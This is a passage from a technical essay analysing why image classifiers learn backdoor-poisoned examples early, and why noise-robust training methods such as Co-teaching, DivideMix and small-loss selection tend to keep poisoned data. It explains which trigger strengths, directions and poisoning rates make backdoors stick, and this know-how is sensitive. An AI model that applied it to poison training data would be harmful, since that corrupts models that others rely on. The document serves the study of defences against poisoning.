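At strength 100, the classifier fits the poisoned inputs almost perfectly, but the backdoor fails on inputs with the weaker trigger. It fails only because the trigger is weaker at test time than in training. If the attacker can use the same strength both times, the third column applies, and a stronger trigger is always better. Flynn and colleagues are considering physical attacks, where the size of a sticker on a stop sign limits the trigger at test time but not in training.

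The formula describes the finished classifier, but the same model also gives the first step of training. Starting from zero weights, that step moves $\theta$ in the direction $(1-2r)\mu + r\alpha v$. Poisoned inputs then have a higher average score for their given label than clean ones if

$$\alpha^2 > \frac{2(1-2r)\|\mu\|^2}{r}.$$

If $\mu$ has length 1, as in a version of the example with variance 1 in every direction, the threshold strength is 6. A trigger of strength 20 therefore puts the poisoned inputs ahead from the first step, but it ends up with less than half the weight of a trigger of strength 4.5.

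This matters for the claim by Li and colleagues that networks learn stronger attacks faster, where "stronger" means having a higher success rate. Flynn and colleagues instead vary the trigger's size in training and hold it fixed at test time. The two findings don't contradict each other, but fitting poisoned examples early is not the same as ending up with a strong backdoor. A backdoor can also be strong without early fitting. At a low poisoning rate, the Dynamic attack still succeeds almost every time, although the network apparently doesn't fit its poisoned examples early.

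Li and colleagues argue that a working attack must have an easily learned trigger, since otherwise the attacker would need many more poisoned examples. Attackers may therefore discard triggers that are hard to learn, which would explain why networks fit the poisoned examples early in nearly all well-known attacks. The pattern would then result more from researchers' choice of which attacks to study than from a property of triggers in general.

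Flynn and colleagues also find that the best trigger direction is the one in which clean inputs vary least. If clean inputs vary a lot in a direction, putting weight on it adds noise to their scores, so the classifier keeps that weight small. If they hardly vary, the weight adds almost no noise. With very weak regularization, halving the standard deviation in the trigger direction doubles the peak weight and halves the trigger strength needed to reach it.

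To test this beyond linear classifiers, Flynn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned. As they strengthened a 2×2 corner patch in training but kept the test trigger fixed, attack success rose and then fell. They also tested 20 trigger directions at equal strength, and the attack worked best in directions where clean pictures vary little. They averaged each result over 25 runs, but they used only two classes and measured success at the end of training, not learning speed.

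### The frequency objection

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) found that networks learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. This seems hard to reconcile with networks learning backdoor examples early, because many triggers contain strong high-frequency patterns.

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) showed this by splitting pictures into waves of different frequencies. Brightness and color usually change gradually across a photograph, so most of its energy is in low frequencies. Pictures with triggers contained much more high-frequency energy, because small patches have sharp edges and blending in an unrelated picture makes neighboring pixels differ more.

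The difference was large enough for a detector to identify triggers that were not in its training data. Zeng and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish clean CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures with random blocks, noise or other changes. A detector given each picture's frequencies detected 90.5% of pictures with a BadNets trigger, while one given the pixels detected 1.4%.

The objection confuses two kinds of frequency, which *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) treats separately. The frequency of an image is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The frequency of a function, which is the kind spectral bias is about, is how quickly the network's output changes as the whole input changes.

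A fine checkerboard shows the difference. Let $v$ be a pattern of alternating +1 and −1 pixels, and let the detector be the weighted sum $v \cdot x$. If we add the pattern to a picture $x_0$ with strength $\alpha$, the detector's output is

$$v \cdot (x_0 + \alpha v) = v \cdot x_0 + \alpha\|v\|^2,$$

which rises in a straight line. The image pattern has the highest possible frequency, but the function that detects it is about as smooth as a function can be. The reverse is also possible. If the label switched each time a picture's average brightness crossed one of seven bands, the image feature would have the lowest possible frequency and the function a high one.

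High image frequency may even help the attacker. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so their contributions to $v \cdot x_0$ nearly cancel, and the detector's output stays close to zero on most clean pictures. Clean pictures therefore vary little in the checkerboard direction, and Flynn and colleagues found attacks most effective in such directions.

Image frequency still matters, though. Fridovich-Keil found that spectral bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. Triggers also don't need high frequencies to work. When Zeng and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of existing triggers, the attacks no longer worked well enough, but they designed smooth triggers that worked better than the filtered ones. Filtering may have weakened the original triggers by removing much of their energy and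 leaving the rest at the frequencies where clean images vary most.

The objection therefore refutes only the idea that triggers are easy because they are low-frequency images. SIG is further evidence against that idea, because its faint stripes form a smooth wave, yet it is one of the slower attacks to be learned. But this comparison can't separate the effect of frequency from that of magnitude. Separating them would require smooth and jagged triggers of equal energy, with the loss on each recorded from the first epoch.

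## Telling the three explanations apart

Changing a real attack usually affects more than one factor at once. A bolder trigger is easier to detect, and it also makes the gradients of the poisoned examples more closely aligned. Adding cover examples makes the trigger's label less reliable while also adding gradients that oppose the backdoor. In a small model, researchers can separately set the number of triggered examples, the reliability of their label and the strength of the trigger.

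### Two features and one training step

Clean inputs are $x = y\mu u$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, $u$ is a direction of length 1, and $\mu$ is the strength of the ordinary class feature. The attacker takes inputs from class $-1$ and adds a trigger, which gives

$$x = -\mu u + \tau v,$$

where $v$ also has length 1 and is at right angles to $u$. Here $\tau$ is the length of the trigger. (In the earlier count of supporters, $\tau$ was a similarity, which corresponds to $\tau^2$ here.)

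Triggered inputs make up a share $p$ of the data. A share $q$ of them are poisoned examples with the target label $+1$, and the rest keep their correct label, $-1$, like cover examples. The share $p$ sets how many gradients can point the same way, $q$ is the trigger's label consistency, and $\tau$ is its strength as a feature.

Logistic regression gives each input a score $\theta \cdot x$ and has the loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\theta \cdot x})$. The quantity $y\theta \cdot x$ is the margin, and a larger margin means a lower loss. At $\theta = 0$ every margin is zero and each example's gradient is $-yx/2$, so the first step moves $\theta$ to $\eta/2$ times the average of $yx$. A clean example contributes $\mu u$ to that average, a poisoned one $-\mu u + \tau v$, and a cover example $\mu u - \tau v$. Weighted by their shares, these add up to

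$$(1-2pq)\,\mu u + p(2q-1)\,\tau v.$$

The margins after the step are therefore

$$m_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\eta}{2}(1-2pq)\mu^2, \qquad m_{\text{poisoned}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[p(2q-1)\tau^2 - (1-2pq)\mu^2\right],$$

and the poisoned examples are ahead if

$$p(2q-1)\,\tau^2 > 2(1-2pq)\,\mu^2.$$

When $q = 1$, this is the threshold already worked out for Flynn and colleagues' model. The table shows how strong the trigger must be at other values of $q$.

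| Label consistency $q$ | Smallest $\tau$, 10% triggered | Smallest $\tau$, 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4\mu$ | $14\mu$ |
| 0.9 | $4.5\mu$ | $16\mu$ |
| 0.75 | $5.8\mu$ | $20\mu$ |
| 0.6 | $9.4\mu$ | $31\mu$ |
| 0.5 | never | never |

When $\tau = 0$, the poisoned examples are ordinary label errors. Their margin is negative, so the first step raises their loss, as it did for the mislabeled cats. The same formula therefore covers both findings about learning order.

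The left side of the condition is a product, so we can't tell from an early fit alone which factor produced it. When few examples are poisoned, doubling the trigger's strength has about the same effect as quadrupling the number of triggered examples. To separate the explanations, an experiment has to change one factor while holding the other two fixed, or measure something that only one of them affects.

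### A loss floor set by label consistency

Later training steps provide such a mark. Suppose first that $q = 1$ and the steps are small. If the clean and poisoned margins ever become equal, every example's gradient is $-yx$ times the same number, so the next step points in the same direction as the first. Whichever group gained more at the first step gains more again, so in this model the other group can never overtake it.

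This changes when $q$ is below 1. Poisoned and cover examples are then identical inputs with different labels, and the classifier has to give them the same score. It does best by giving the target label a probability of $q$, which leaves the poisoned examples with a loss of

$$-\log q.$$

That is 0.11 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.69 at $q = 0.5$. The clean loss keeps falling toward zero, so it eventually drops below the poisoned loss, even if the trigger is strong enough to make the poisoned loss lower at first.

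The number of triggered examples and the strength of the trigger affect only how fast the poisoned loss falls. Label consistency affects that speed and also sets a floor on the loss. A real network can get below the floor by memorizing individual pictures or by finding a more specific feature that distinguishes the two kinds of triggered picture. If the loss drops quickly and then stalls near $-\log q$ before the network does either, that would suggest label consistency is the limiting factor.

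### What the model leaves out

With ten classes the trigger meets less opposition. The count of supporters in the section on gradient coherence, rewritten in the present notation with $q = 1$, gives the condition

$$\tau^2 > \frac{(1-2p)\,\mu^2}{9p},$$

an eighteenth of the two-class value. The trigger then needs a strength of only $0.94\mu$ at 10% poisoning and $3.3\mu$ at 1%. Consistency also counts differently. In the two-class model, one cover example cancels the push from one poisoned example, while with ten classes it takes nine. Adding one cover example for every poisoned one therefore weakens the initial push by only a ninth. The floor is the same in both cases, because $-\log q$ doesn't depend on the number of classes.

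The margin of the clean examples after the first step doesn't depend on $\tau$, but a stronger trigger does affect them later. It makes the classifier fit the poisoned examples sooner, and once fitted, those examples stop pushing the classifier away from $u$. Flynn and colleagues find a corresponding effect at the end of training. Both in theory and in an 18-layer network, accuracy on clean inputs rises as the training trigger gets stronger.

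With enough data, variation within the classes averages out of the first step, so the two average margins keep their order. But the margins of individual examples spread out and overlap, and the argument that the order never changes no longer holds.

The small model's most serious omission is depth. A deep network can build a detector for the trigger during training, which in effect makes $\tau$ grow. A rare trigger then needs less strength than the small model implies, as Seddik and Seddik found for attack success after training. The small model also treats size as the only thing that makes a trigger easy to learn, so it can't represent a trigger that is large but takes several layers to recognize.

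### What each explanation predicts

The table treats consistency and ease as if each were the only factor affecting learning time. Nobody defends either explanation that strictly, but this simplification makes clear which experiment bears on which claim.

| Change, with all else fixed | Label consistency alone | Easy feature alone | Gradient coherence | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More triggered examples | no change | no change | earlier | earlier |
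| Trigger goes with the target label less often | later | no change | later, because different labels give opposing gradients | later, with a loss floor |
| Stronger trigger | no change | earlier | earlier, because the shared part of the gradients grows | earlier |
| Different trigger in each picture, equally strong | no change, if any trigger counts as the feature | later, if no simple rule detects them all | later | later |

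Coherence and the small model agree in every row because the model's margins are sums of the same inner products that coherence is based on. This fits the earlier conclusion that coherence isn't a separate cause.

There is fairly good evidence that the number of examples matters. Some of it comes from the loss curves of Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) provides more, using a defense that adds a side branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. The branch absorbed it faster as the poisoning rate rose. At a rate of 1%, the branch also learned something about the clean pictures under BadNets and Blend, as you would expect if the poisoned examples were not learned as far ahead of the clean ones.

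Stronger triggers also made the loss on poisoned examples fall faster in Wu and colleagues' Blend and SIG runs. Consistency can't be the whole explanation, because learning speed changes with two factors that don't affect consistency.

### An earlier study in which clean examples came first

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018), an earlier study mentioned in the related-work section of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, reports the opposite result. Shen and Sanghavi trained a 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned pictures, each with a small X-shaped or L-shaped mark. Early in training, the network was more accurate on the clean examples than on the poisoned ones, counting a prediction on a poisoned example as correct when it matched the false label. The backdoor still worked in the end, and the network classified 96% to 98%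 of marked test pictures as the target class in four poisoned datasets.

The number of poisoned pictures is a better candidate for explaining the difference than the type of attack. Shen and Sanghavi used 250, or 0.5% of the training set, and Li and colleagues used 5,000, or 10%. In the small model, the trigger has to be about five times as strong at 0.5% as at 10% to put the poisoned examples ahead, and the ratio is the same with ten classes. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study covering only simple BadNets attacks, but that can't be the main reason, because their own network learned BadNets attacks almost completely within two epochs.

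Other differences could contribute. The marks differed from Li and colleagues' grid pattern, and some sat near the middle of the picture, on top of the object. Accuracy can also rank two groups differently from loss. But the two studies are consistent if the reversal depends on the poisoning rate, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that it does.

Shen and Sanghavi also gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels according to a fixed rule, so that every mislabeled picture of one class got the same wrong label. The network was again more accurate on the clean pictures early in training. These errors are far more consistent than random ones and far more numerous than most backdoor examples, but they have no trigger. The result matches the earlier prediction that networks learn flips between two fixed classes late. A repeated wrong label is not enough to make a network learn the mislabeled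 pictures early if they share no feature that distinguishes them from correctly labeled pictures of the same class.

### When BadNets is slow at higher rates

The poisoning rate doesn't explain every exception. In the BadNets runs where Wu and colleagues saw the loss fall more slowly on poisoned examples than on clean ones, the attack still had a high success rate by the end of training.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the BadNets patch is too small to survive data augmentation. Li and colleagues trained without it because augmentation hinders backdoors, so the two results are compatible.

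A rough calculation supports the suspicion. Li and colleagues tested defenses with a common form of augmentation that pads a 32×32 picture by four pixels on each side and cuts out a new random 32×32 window every epoch. Of the 81 possible windows, 25 keep all of a 3×3 patch in the corner of the picture and 32 remove it completely. So in any one epoch, about 40% of the poisoned pictures would be label errors with no trigger. The patches that survive appear in many different places, and mirroring half the pictures doubles the number of places. Cropping removes only the edges of a pattern blended over the whole picture.

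In the small model's terms, augmentation lowers the number of examples that share a trigger and makes the trigger more varied, but the label consistency of the visible patch stays at 1. So if Wu and colleagues are right about the cause of this exception, it is another case in which a fully consistent trigger isn't learned first.

The apparent slow learning might also be partly an effect of measurement. If the plotted losses come from augmented pictures, the poisoned average includes the 40% without a patch. Suppose the network has learned the patch perfectly, so its loss is 0 wherever the patch is visible, but it assigns the patchless pictures to their true classes and has a loss of 4.5 on each. The average is then about 1.8, which looks like slow learning. Measuring the loss on unaugmented pictures would settle this.

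Another result suggests that the patch's position matters. When Wu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a patch in the top left corner, a patch in the top right corner could also activate the backdoor, but one in a bottom corner couldn't. Mirroring images left to right during training would produce this pattern. The pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so the network's response to a patch doesn't always depend on position in this way.

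Attackers can also narrow the gap between the poisoned and clean losses on purpose.

### Several labels for one trigger

Attacks with several target classes come in two main forms, which behave differently in the small model. In a two-class all-to-all attack with one trigger, a triggered input $y\mu u + \tau v$ has the label $-y$ and contributes $-\mu u - y\tau v$ to the first step. Since $y$ is positive as often as negative, the trigger terms cancel. Whatever the trigger's strength, the margin of a poisoned example is therefore proportional to $-(1-2p)\mu^2$, the same as for a label error without a trigger.

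If each target class has its own trigger, each trigger has a consistency of 1 but appears in only some of the poisoned examples. With $k$ triggers, each appears in a share $p/k$ of the data, and the strength needed for an early fit rises by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. In a training set with 10% poisoning, each of ten triggers would need to be about three times as strong as a single trigger. Networks should still learn separate triggers sooner than a single trigger whose label depends on the object.

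The available evidence doesn't test this directly. The all-to-all attack in *Backdoor Learning Curves* fell well short of full success with 5% of the examples poisoned. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for six single-target attacks, and four of them reached nearly 100% success at a rate of 0.5%. The gap fits the prediction that several targets slow the backdoor down, but the experiments used different networks and datasets, and success on test pictures doesn't measure the order in which a network learns its training examples. Li and colleagues published loss curves only for single-target attacks.

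Cover examples also give one trigger several labels, and here the loss floor suggests why Anti-Backdoor Learning mostly failed in the tests by Qi and colleagues. In its early phase, the method raises the loss of any example that drops below a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.5. Clean examples stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones fall below it so quickly that the method can collect them by taking the examples with the lowest losses. But the floor is 0.69 at a consistency of 0.5 and 1.1 at a consistency of one third. A network that relies on the trigger alone can't bring the poisoned examples below the threshold in either case, so clean examples will have the lowest losses.

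This explains the failures better than a weak initial push, because with ten classes an equal number of cover examples reduces that push by only a ninth. It is still a conjecture, since Qi and colleagues measured attack success after the defense, not the loss during training. It also assumes that the network hasn't yet learned a more specific feature, such as the combination of trigger and source class in TaCT.

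### A different trigger in every picture

Image-specific triggers change how much the poisoned examples have in common, while the label can stay fully consistent. If each poisoned example has its own trigger direction, any two of which have a cosine of $c$, then with many poisoned examples the push through the trigger falls from $p\tau^2$ to about $pc\tau^2$. The trigger strength required therefore rises by a factor of $1/\sqrt{c}$. At 10% poisoning, it goes from $4\mu$ to $8\mu$ if $c = 0.25$. If the triggers have nothing in common, the network can learn each one only from its own example. In a training set of 50,000, the trigger would then have to be about 280 times as strong as the class feature.

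Li and colleagues found that the network fit the Dynamic attack's backdoor examples early at 10% poisoning. This therefore suggests that some layer of the network represented the triggers similarly from an early stage, even though their pixels differed. The triggers probably shared a style, since a single program generated all of them.

Networks still seem to learn backdoor examples early at lower poisoning rates, but only down to some limit. With 1% of the pictures poisoned, Anti-Backdoor Learning cut the success rate of the Dynamic attack from 99.9% to 13.4% and that of BadNets from 99.5% to 3.0%. At the 0.3% rate that Qi and colleagues used, the same defense barely worked. If the defense's success is a fair proxy for learning order, the order changes somewhere between those rates, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

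Dynamic and WaNet are poor tests of variety alone because they often come with cover examples. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the attacker also adds triggers to an extra 10% of the training pictures for Dynamic and 20% for WaNet without changing their labels. At a 10% poisoning rate, the trigger's consistency is then one half for Dynamic and one third for WaNet. If a network learns these backdoor examples late, the cause could be the variety of the triggers or their mixed labels.

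Wu and colleagues also report that, after training, the loss on poisoned pictures was much more sensitive to small parameter changes for the image-specific attacks Dynamic, ISSBA and WaNet than for most attacks with a fixed trigger. High sensitivity makes the one-step formula less accurate, because the gradient changes a lot within a single step. But the loss was just as sensitive for BadNets, which uses the same trigger in every picture, and Wu and colleagues didn't publish loss curves for the image-specific attacks, so we can't tell from this measurement whether the network learned those attacks late.

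### The missing comparison

The attacks that Qi and colleagues compared differed in their triggers and poisoning rates as well as in label consistency. Qi and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all did not vary consistency alone while recording the loss from the start of training, so there is no direct test of the row in the prediction table that most clearly separates consistency from ease.

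The experiment would take little compute. It would use one fixed trigger, one network and 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, and add cover examples from the other classes in steps, from zero to nine per poisoned picture. Consistency would then fall from 1 to 0.1. If only ease mattered, the poisoned loss would follow the same curve each time. The ten-class calculation instead predicts that a few cover examples hardly slow the initial drop but stop it early, at a loss of 0.69 with 500 cover examples. With 4,500, the loss shouldn't drop below 2.3 until the network starts to memorize.

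One more run would separate the effect of label consistency from the effect of the number of agreeing gradients. With ten classes, 444 poisoned pictures and no cover examples give about the same initial push through the trigger as 500 poisoned pictures with 500 cover examples. The loss on the poisoned pictures should start to fall at nearly the same speed in both runs, but only the run without cover examples should continue toward zero. If both losses flattened at the same level, or neither flattened, label consistency would have no effect beyond its contribution to the initial push. The number of agreeing gradients and the strength of the trigger would then be enough to explain why the network learns backdoor examples before randomly mislabeled ones.

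## What noise-robust training does to poisoned data

Noise-robust training is meant to produce an accurate network from data with some wrong labels. Most methods rely on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones, so they treat a low loss or the network's early predictions as evidence of the correct label. This evidence is misleading if the network fits the poisoned examples early.

### Small-loss selection

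Co-teaching, the method of Han and colleagues, trains two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each batch of 128 examples:

1. Both networks compute the loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the share $R$ of the batch on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network takes a training step on the examples that the *other* network selected.

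After epoch $T$, the share becomes

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min(T/10,\ 1),$$

where $\tau$ is the estimated share of wrong labels. With $\tau = 0.1$, the networks start with all the data, keep 98% after two epochs and keep 90% from the tenth epoch on. The share starts high because the losses of an untrained network reveal little about the labels, and it falls before the networks can memorize the errors. Han and colleagues use two networks because a single one would keep training on its own mistaken selections. Two networks with different starting weights should make different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

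Co-teaching works well for random label errors. On MNIST with half the labels randomly wrong, it ended with a test accuracy of 91%, compared with 66% for ordinary training.

Neither of Co-teaching's precautions should help against a backdoor that is learned early. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the network had fitted most kinds of poisoned example after two epochs, when Co-teaching would still be keeping 98% of the data. The two networks also make the same mistake, because both are trained on the same trigger with the same label, so each selects the poisoned pictures for the other.

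Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned, and a filter discards the 5,000 examples with the highest loss. If all the poisoned examples have a low loss, the filter discards only clean ones. That leaves 40,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned examples, so the poisoning rate rises from 10% to 11.1%. In general, a filter that discards a share $d$ of the data but none of the poisoned examples raises the poisoning rate from $p$ to $p/(1-d)$.

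Now suppose that another 5,000 examples have random wrong labels, and that these have the highest losses of all.

| Training set | Discarded | Clean left | Mislabeled left | Poisoned left | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 clean, 5,000 poisoned | 5,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 11.1% |
| 40,000 clean, 5,000 mislabeled, 5,000 poisoned | 5,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 11.1% |
| 40,000 clean, 5,000 mislabeled, 5,000 poisoned | 10,000 | 35,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 12.5% |

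In the second row, the filter removes every random error and keeps every poisoned example. Accuracy on ordinary pictures should improve, so the user would probably conclude that the filter worked. In the third row, the user correctly estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong, which makes the poisoning rate even higher.

Poisoned examples pass a noise filter as long as their losses stay out of the top 10%. The filter could therefore keep nearly all the poison even when most of the lowest-loss examples are clean, as they were in Li and colleagues' test after 20 epochs of ordinary training.

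A filter that removes most of the poisoned pictures may not be enough. Some attacks succeed with as few as 50, so the filter would have to discard about 99% of the 5,000 poisoned pictures.

### Splitting the losses into two groups

*DivideMix* (2020) estimates from the losses themselves which labels to trust. After a warm-up period of ordinary training, it fits two bell curves to the losses of all training examples at every epoch. The probability that example $i$ has a correct label is then

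$$w_i = \frac{\pi_1\, N(\ell_i;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\, N(\ell_i;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + \pi_2\, N(\ell_i;\, \mu_2, \sigma_2^2)}, \qquad \mu_1 < \mu_2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss, $N$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of the data that belong to each curve. As in Co-teaching, there are two networks, and each one's losses determine the split for the other.

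Examples with a high $w_i$ keep their labels. According to *EvidentialMix* (2020), DivideMix discards the labels of the rest but keeps the pictures. It then trains the network with MixMatch, which learns from labeled and unlabeled pictures together, using the network's own predictions as labels for the unlabeled ones.

The split by loss assumes two groups of examples, but a poisoned dataset with random errors contains three. Suppose the average loss is 0.05 for poisoned examples, 0.5 for clean ones and 4 for randomly mislabeled ones. The curve fitted to the lower losses will probably cover both the poisoned and the clean examples, so the poisoned examples keep their labels.

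If there are no random errors, splitting the data by loss after only a few epochs could keep the labels of the poisoned pictures and discard those of the clean ones. At that stage, the poisoned losses may be near zero while the clean losses are still well above it. A longer warm-up would make this less likely, because the clean losses would have time to fall.

The *DivideMix* paper warns that a network tends to confirm its own mistakes if it splits the data it trains on. If a mislabeled example gets into the labeled group, the network overfits its label, which keeps the loss low and the example in the group. To avoid this, DivideMix trains two networks that split the data for each other, but that doesn't help if both have learned the same backdoor. *SemiNLL* (2020) points out that DivideMix splits the data only once per epoch, so the effect of wrong splits accumulates until the next one,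 and it proposes splitting each batch instead. More frequent splits help if an example's loss becomes better evidence about its label as the network learns, but a poisoned example's loss doesn't, because it just keeps falling.

Removing the label may not help either. The trigger is still in the image, so a network that has learned the backdoor will predict the target class and train on that prediction.

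### A direct test on poisoned data

Liu (2022), in *Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks Under Data Corruption*, a doctoral thesis, tested three existing noise-robust methods on backdoor attacks:

- **Self-paced learning (SPL)** is small-loss selection with a single network.
- **Provable Robust Learning (PRL)** keeps the examples with the smallest $\|p - y\|$, where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class.
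- **Bootstrap** keeps every example but replaces its label with a weighted average of the label and the network's current prediction.

Bootstrap averages each training label with the network's prediction, so it relies on the predictions being better than the wrong labels. Early in training, a network usually predicts "cat" for a cat labeled "dog", so averaging moves the label toward the truth. If the network already predicts "airplane" for a frog with a checkerboard that is labeled "airplane", averaging leaves the wrong label unchanged.

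Liu trained a ResNet-32 (a 32-layer network) on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 15% to 45% of the examples poisoned, much more than in most attacks. The trigger was either a 3×3 checkerboard in the bottom right corner or a fixed pattern of random noise blended into the whole picture at 10% strength. The table gives the accuracy on test pictures with the trigger, counting a prediction as correct if it matches the *true* class. Liu doesn't report attack success rates, but an accuracy near 2%, well below the 10% expected from guessing, indicates that the backdoor works.

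| Trigger | Poisoned | Ordinary training | SPL | PRL | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 15% | 2.1% | 34.6% | 81.7% | 2.1% |
| Checkerboard | 25% | 2.1% | 10.9% | 45.9% | 2.0% |
| Checkerboard | 35% | 2.0% | 11.7% | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| Checkerboard | 45% | 1.9% | 12.3% | 17.5% | 1.9% |
| Blended noise | 15% | 2.3% | 11.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Blended noise | 25% | 2.0% | 11.6% | 6.8% | 2.1% |
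| Blended noise | 35% | 2.0% | 12.7% | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Blended noise | 45% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 1.8% |

Bootstrap made no difference, and SPL achieved little outside the first row. SPL also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. With blended noise, that accuracy fell from 76% at the lowest poisoning rate to 49% at the highest, while ordinary training stayed at about 85%. You would expect this if SPL was discarding clean pictures. If it discarded 45% of the data and kept all the poison, 22,500 of the remaining 27,500 pictures would be poisoned. But small-loss selection can also reduce accuracy when there is no backdoor, by discarding difficult pictures, so the drop isn't proof.

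Results on MNIST suggest that the trigger makes a large difference. Han and colleagues used small-loss selection to train a single network on digits, 45% of which were mislabeled by a fixed rule, and the network reached 81% test accuracy. Liu tested SPL on digits, 45% of which had both systematically wrong labels and a checkerboard trigger. Accuracy was 61% on ordinary digits and 13% on digits with the checkerboard. The comparison is rough because the networks differed.

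Liu says the methods failed because they deal only with the labels, while a backdoor attack also corrupts the pictures. The thesis proposes versions that add adversarial training, but it doesn't measure learning order.

The attack also had several target classes, which probably makes the network learn the poisoned examples more slowly, so this is an imperfect test of the reversal. Small-loss selection can still fail if the network fits the poisoned examples before the most difficult clean ones.

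The clearest exception is PRL against the checkerboard at 15%. Its accuracy was 81.7% on pictures with the trigger and 82.1% on pictures without it, so the trigger had almost no effect. PRL and SPL use similar rules but treat confident mistakes differently. Two examples whose labels have a predicted probability of 0.1 both have a loss of 2.3, but $\|p - y\|$ is 1.27 if the network gives the remaining 0.9 to a single other class and 0.95 if it spreads the 0.9 evenly over the other nine.

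PRL therefore discards an example sooner if the network is confident that it belongs to another class. For example, it would discard a poisoned frog that the network still recognizes as a frog before it discards a blurry clean picture. This could explain PRL's advantage if the network recognized the frogs before it learned the trigger. But the advantage was unreliable. At a 25% poisoning rate, the standard deviation over three runs was 25 points, so PRL must have resisted the backdoor far better in some runs than in others.

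### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving. It relies on the network having learned the general patterns by then, but few of the wrong labels.

The network may already have learned a backdoor by that point. In all five of the attacks from Zhang and colleagues tabulated earlier, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time by epoch 10, when clean accuracy was at most 82%. Stopping before the network learned the backdoor would have left clean accuracy even lower.

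If the held-out examples come from the same poisoned dataset, the backdoor even raises a network's measured accuracy. Suppose 10% of the held-out examples are poisoned and a network classifies 90% of the clean ones correctly. With a perfect backdoor, it also matches the label of every poisoned example, so its measured accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 91\%$. Without the backdoor, it would match almost none of those labels and score about 81%. Clean held-out examples would remove this bias, but they contain no triggers, so they wouldn't reveal the backdoor either.

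Early stopping is more likely to work when the poisoned examples are few and the network learns the clean ones first, as in Shen and Sanghavi's experiment. But the user would still have to stop training before the network learns the backdoor, and can't see when that happens.

Early-learning regularization, which Liu, Razavian and colleagues proposed for random errors, has a similar weakness. It lets training continue but pushes the network's predictions toward a running average of its past predictions. If those past predictions already reflect the backdoor, the method helps preserve it.

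### Losses that give less weight to hard examples

A different approach keeps all the examples but changes the loss. For cross-entropy, the gradient is

$$-\frac{1}{p_y}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the label. The factor $1/p_y$ gives the most weight to examples that the network gets badly wrong, and many of these have wrong labels. Mean absolute error, $1 - p_y$, drops this factor.

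Mean absolute error is provably robust to symmetric noise. For any picture, its values over the $K$ possible labels always add up to $K - 1$. If each label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the expected loss is therefore

$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon K}{K-1}\right)(1 - p_{y^*}) + \epsilon,$$

where $y^*$ is the true class. As long as $\epsilon$ is below $(K-1)/K$, the network can lower this only by giving the true class a higher probability. With ten classes, that allows for up to 90% wrong labels.

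The proof requires the wrong labels to be random for every kind of picture. If frogs with a checkerboard are always labeled "airplane", then predicting "airplane" minimizes the loss on those pictures, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Mean absolute error also learns poorly in practice. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise*, found that a network trained with it on CIFAR-100 (with 40% label noise) fitted fewer than 10% of even the correctly labeled examples. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) proposes a compromise with an adjustable number $q$:

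$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla_\theta L_q = -p_y^{\,q-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_y = p_y^{\,q}\,\nabla_\theta(-\log p_y).$$

The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy, and at $q = 1$ it is mean absolute error. These are the weights for $q = 0.7$:

| Example | $p_y$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned picture that the network has fitted | 0.99 | 0.99 |
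| Hard clean picture | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Any picture before training, with ten classes | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Randomly mislabeled cat after the network has learned what cats look like | 0.011 | 0.04 |

The loss gives the mislabeled cat almost no weight, as intended, but barely reduces the weight of the fitted poisoned picture. The poisoned picture still contributes little to training, because the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the score for the given label has size $1 - p_y$, which is small for a fitted example. The weighted gradient is about 0.01 for the poisoned picture and 0.26 for the hard clean one, whose gradient the weighting has cut by two thirds. The backdoor survives because nothing in training counteracts it.

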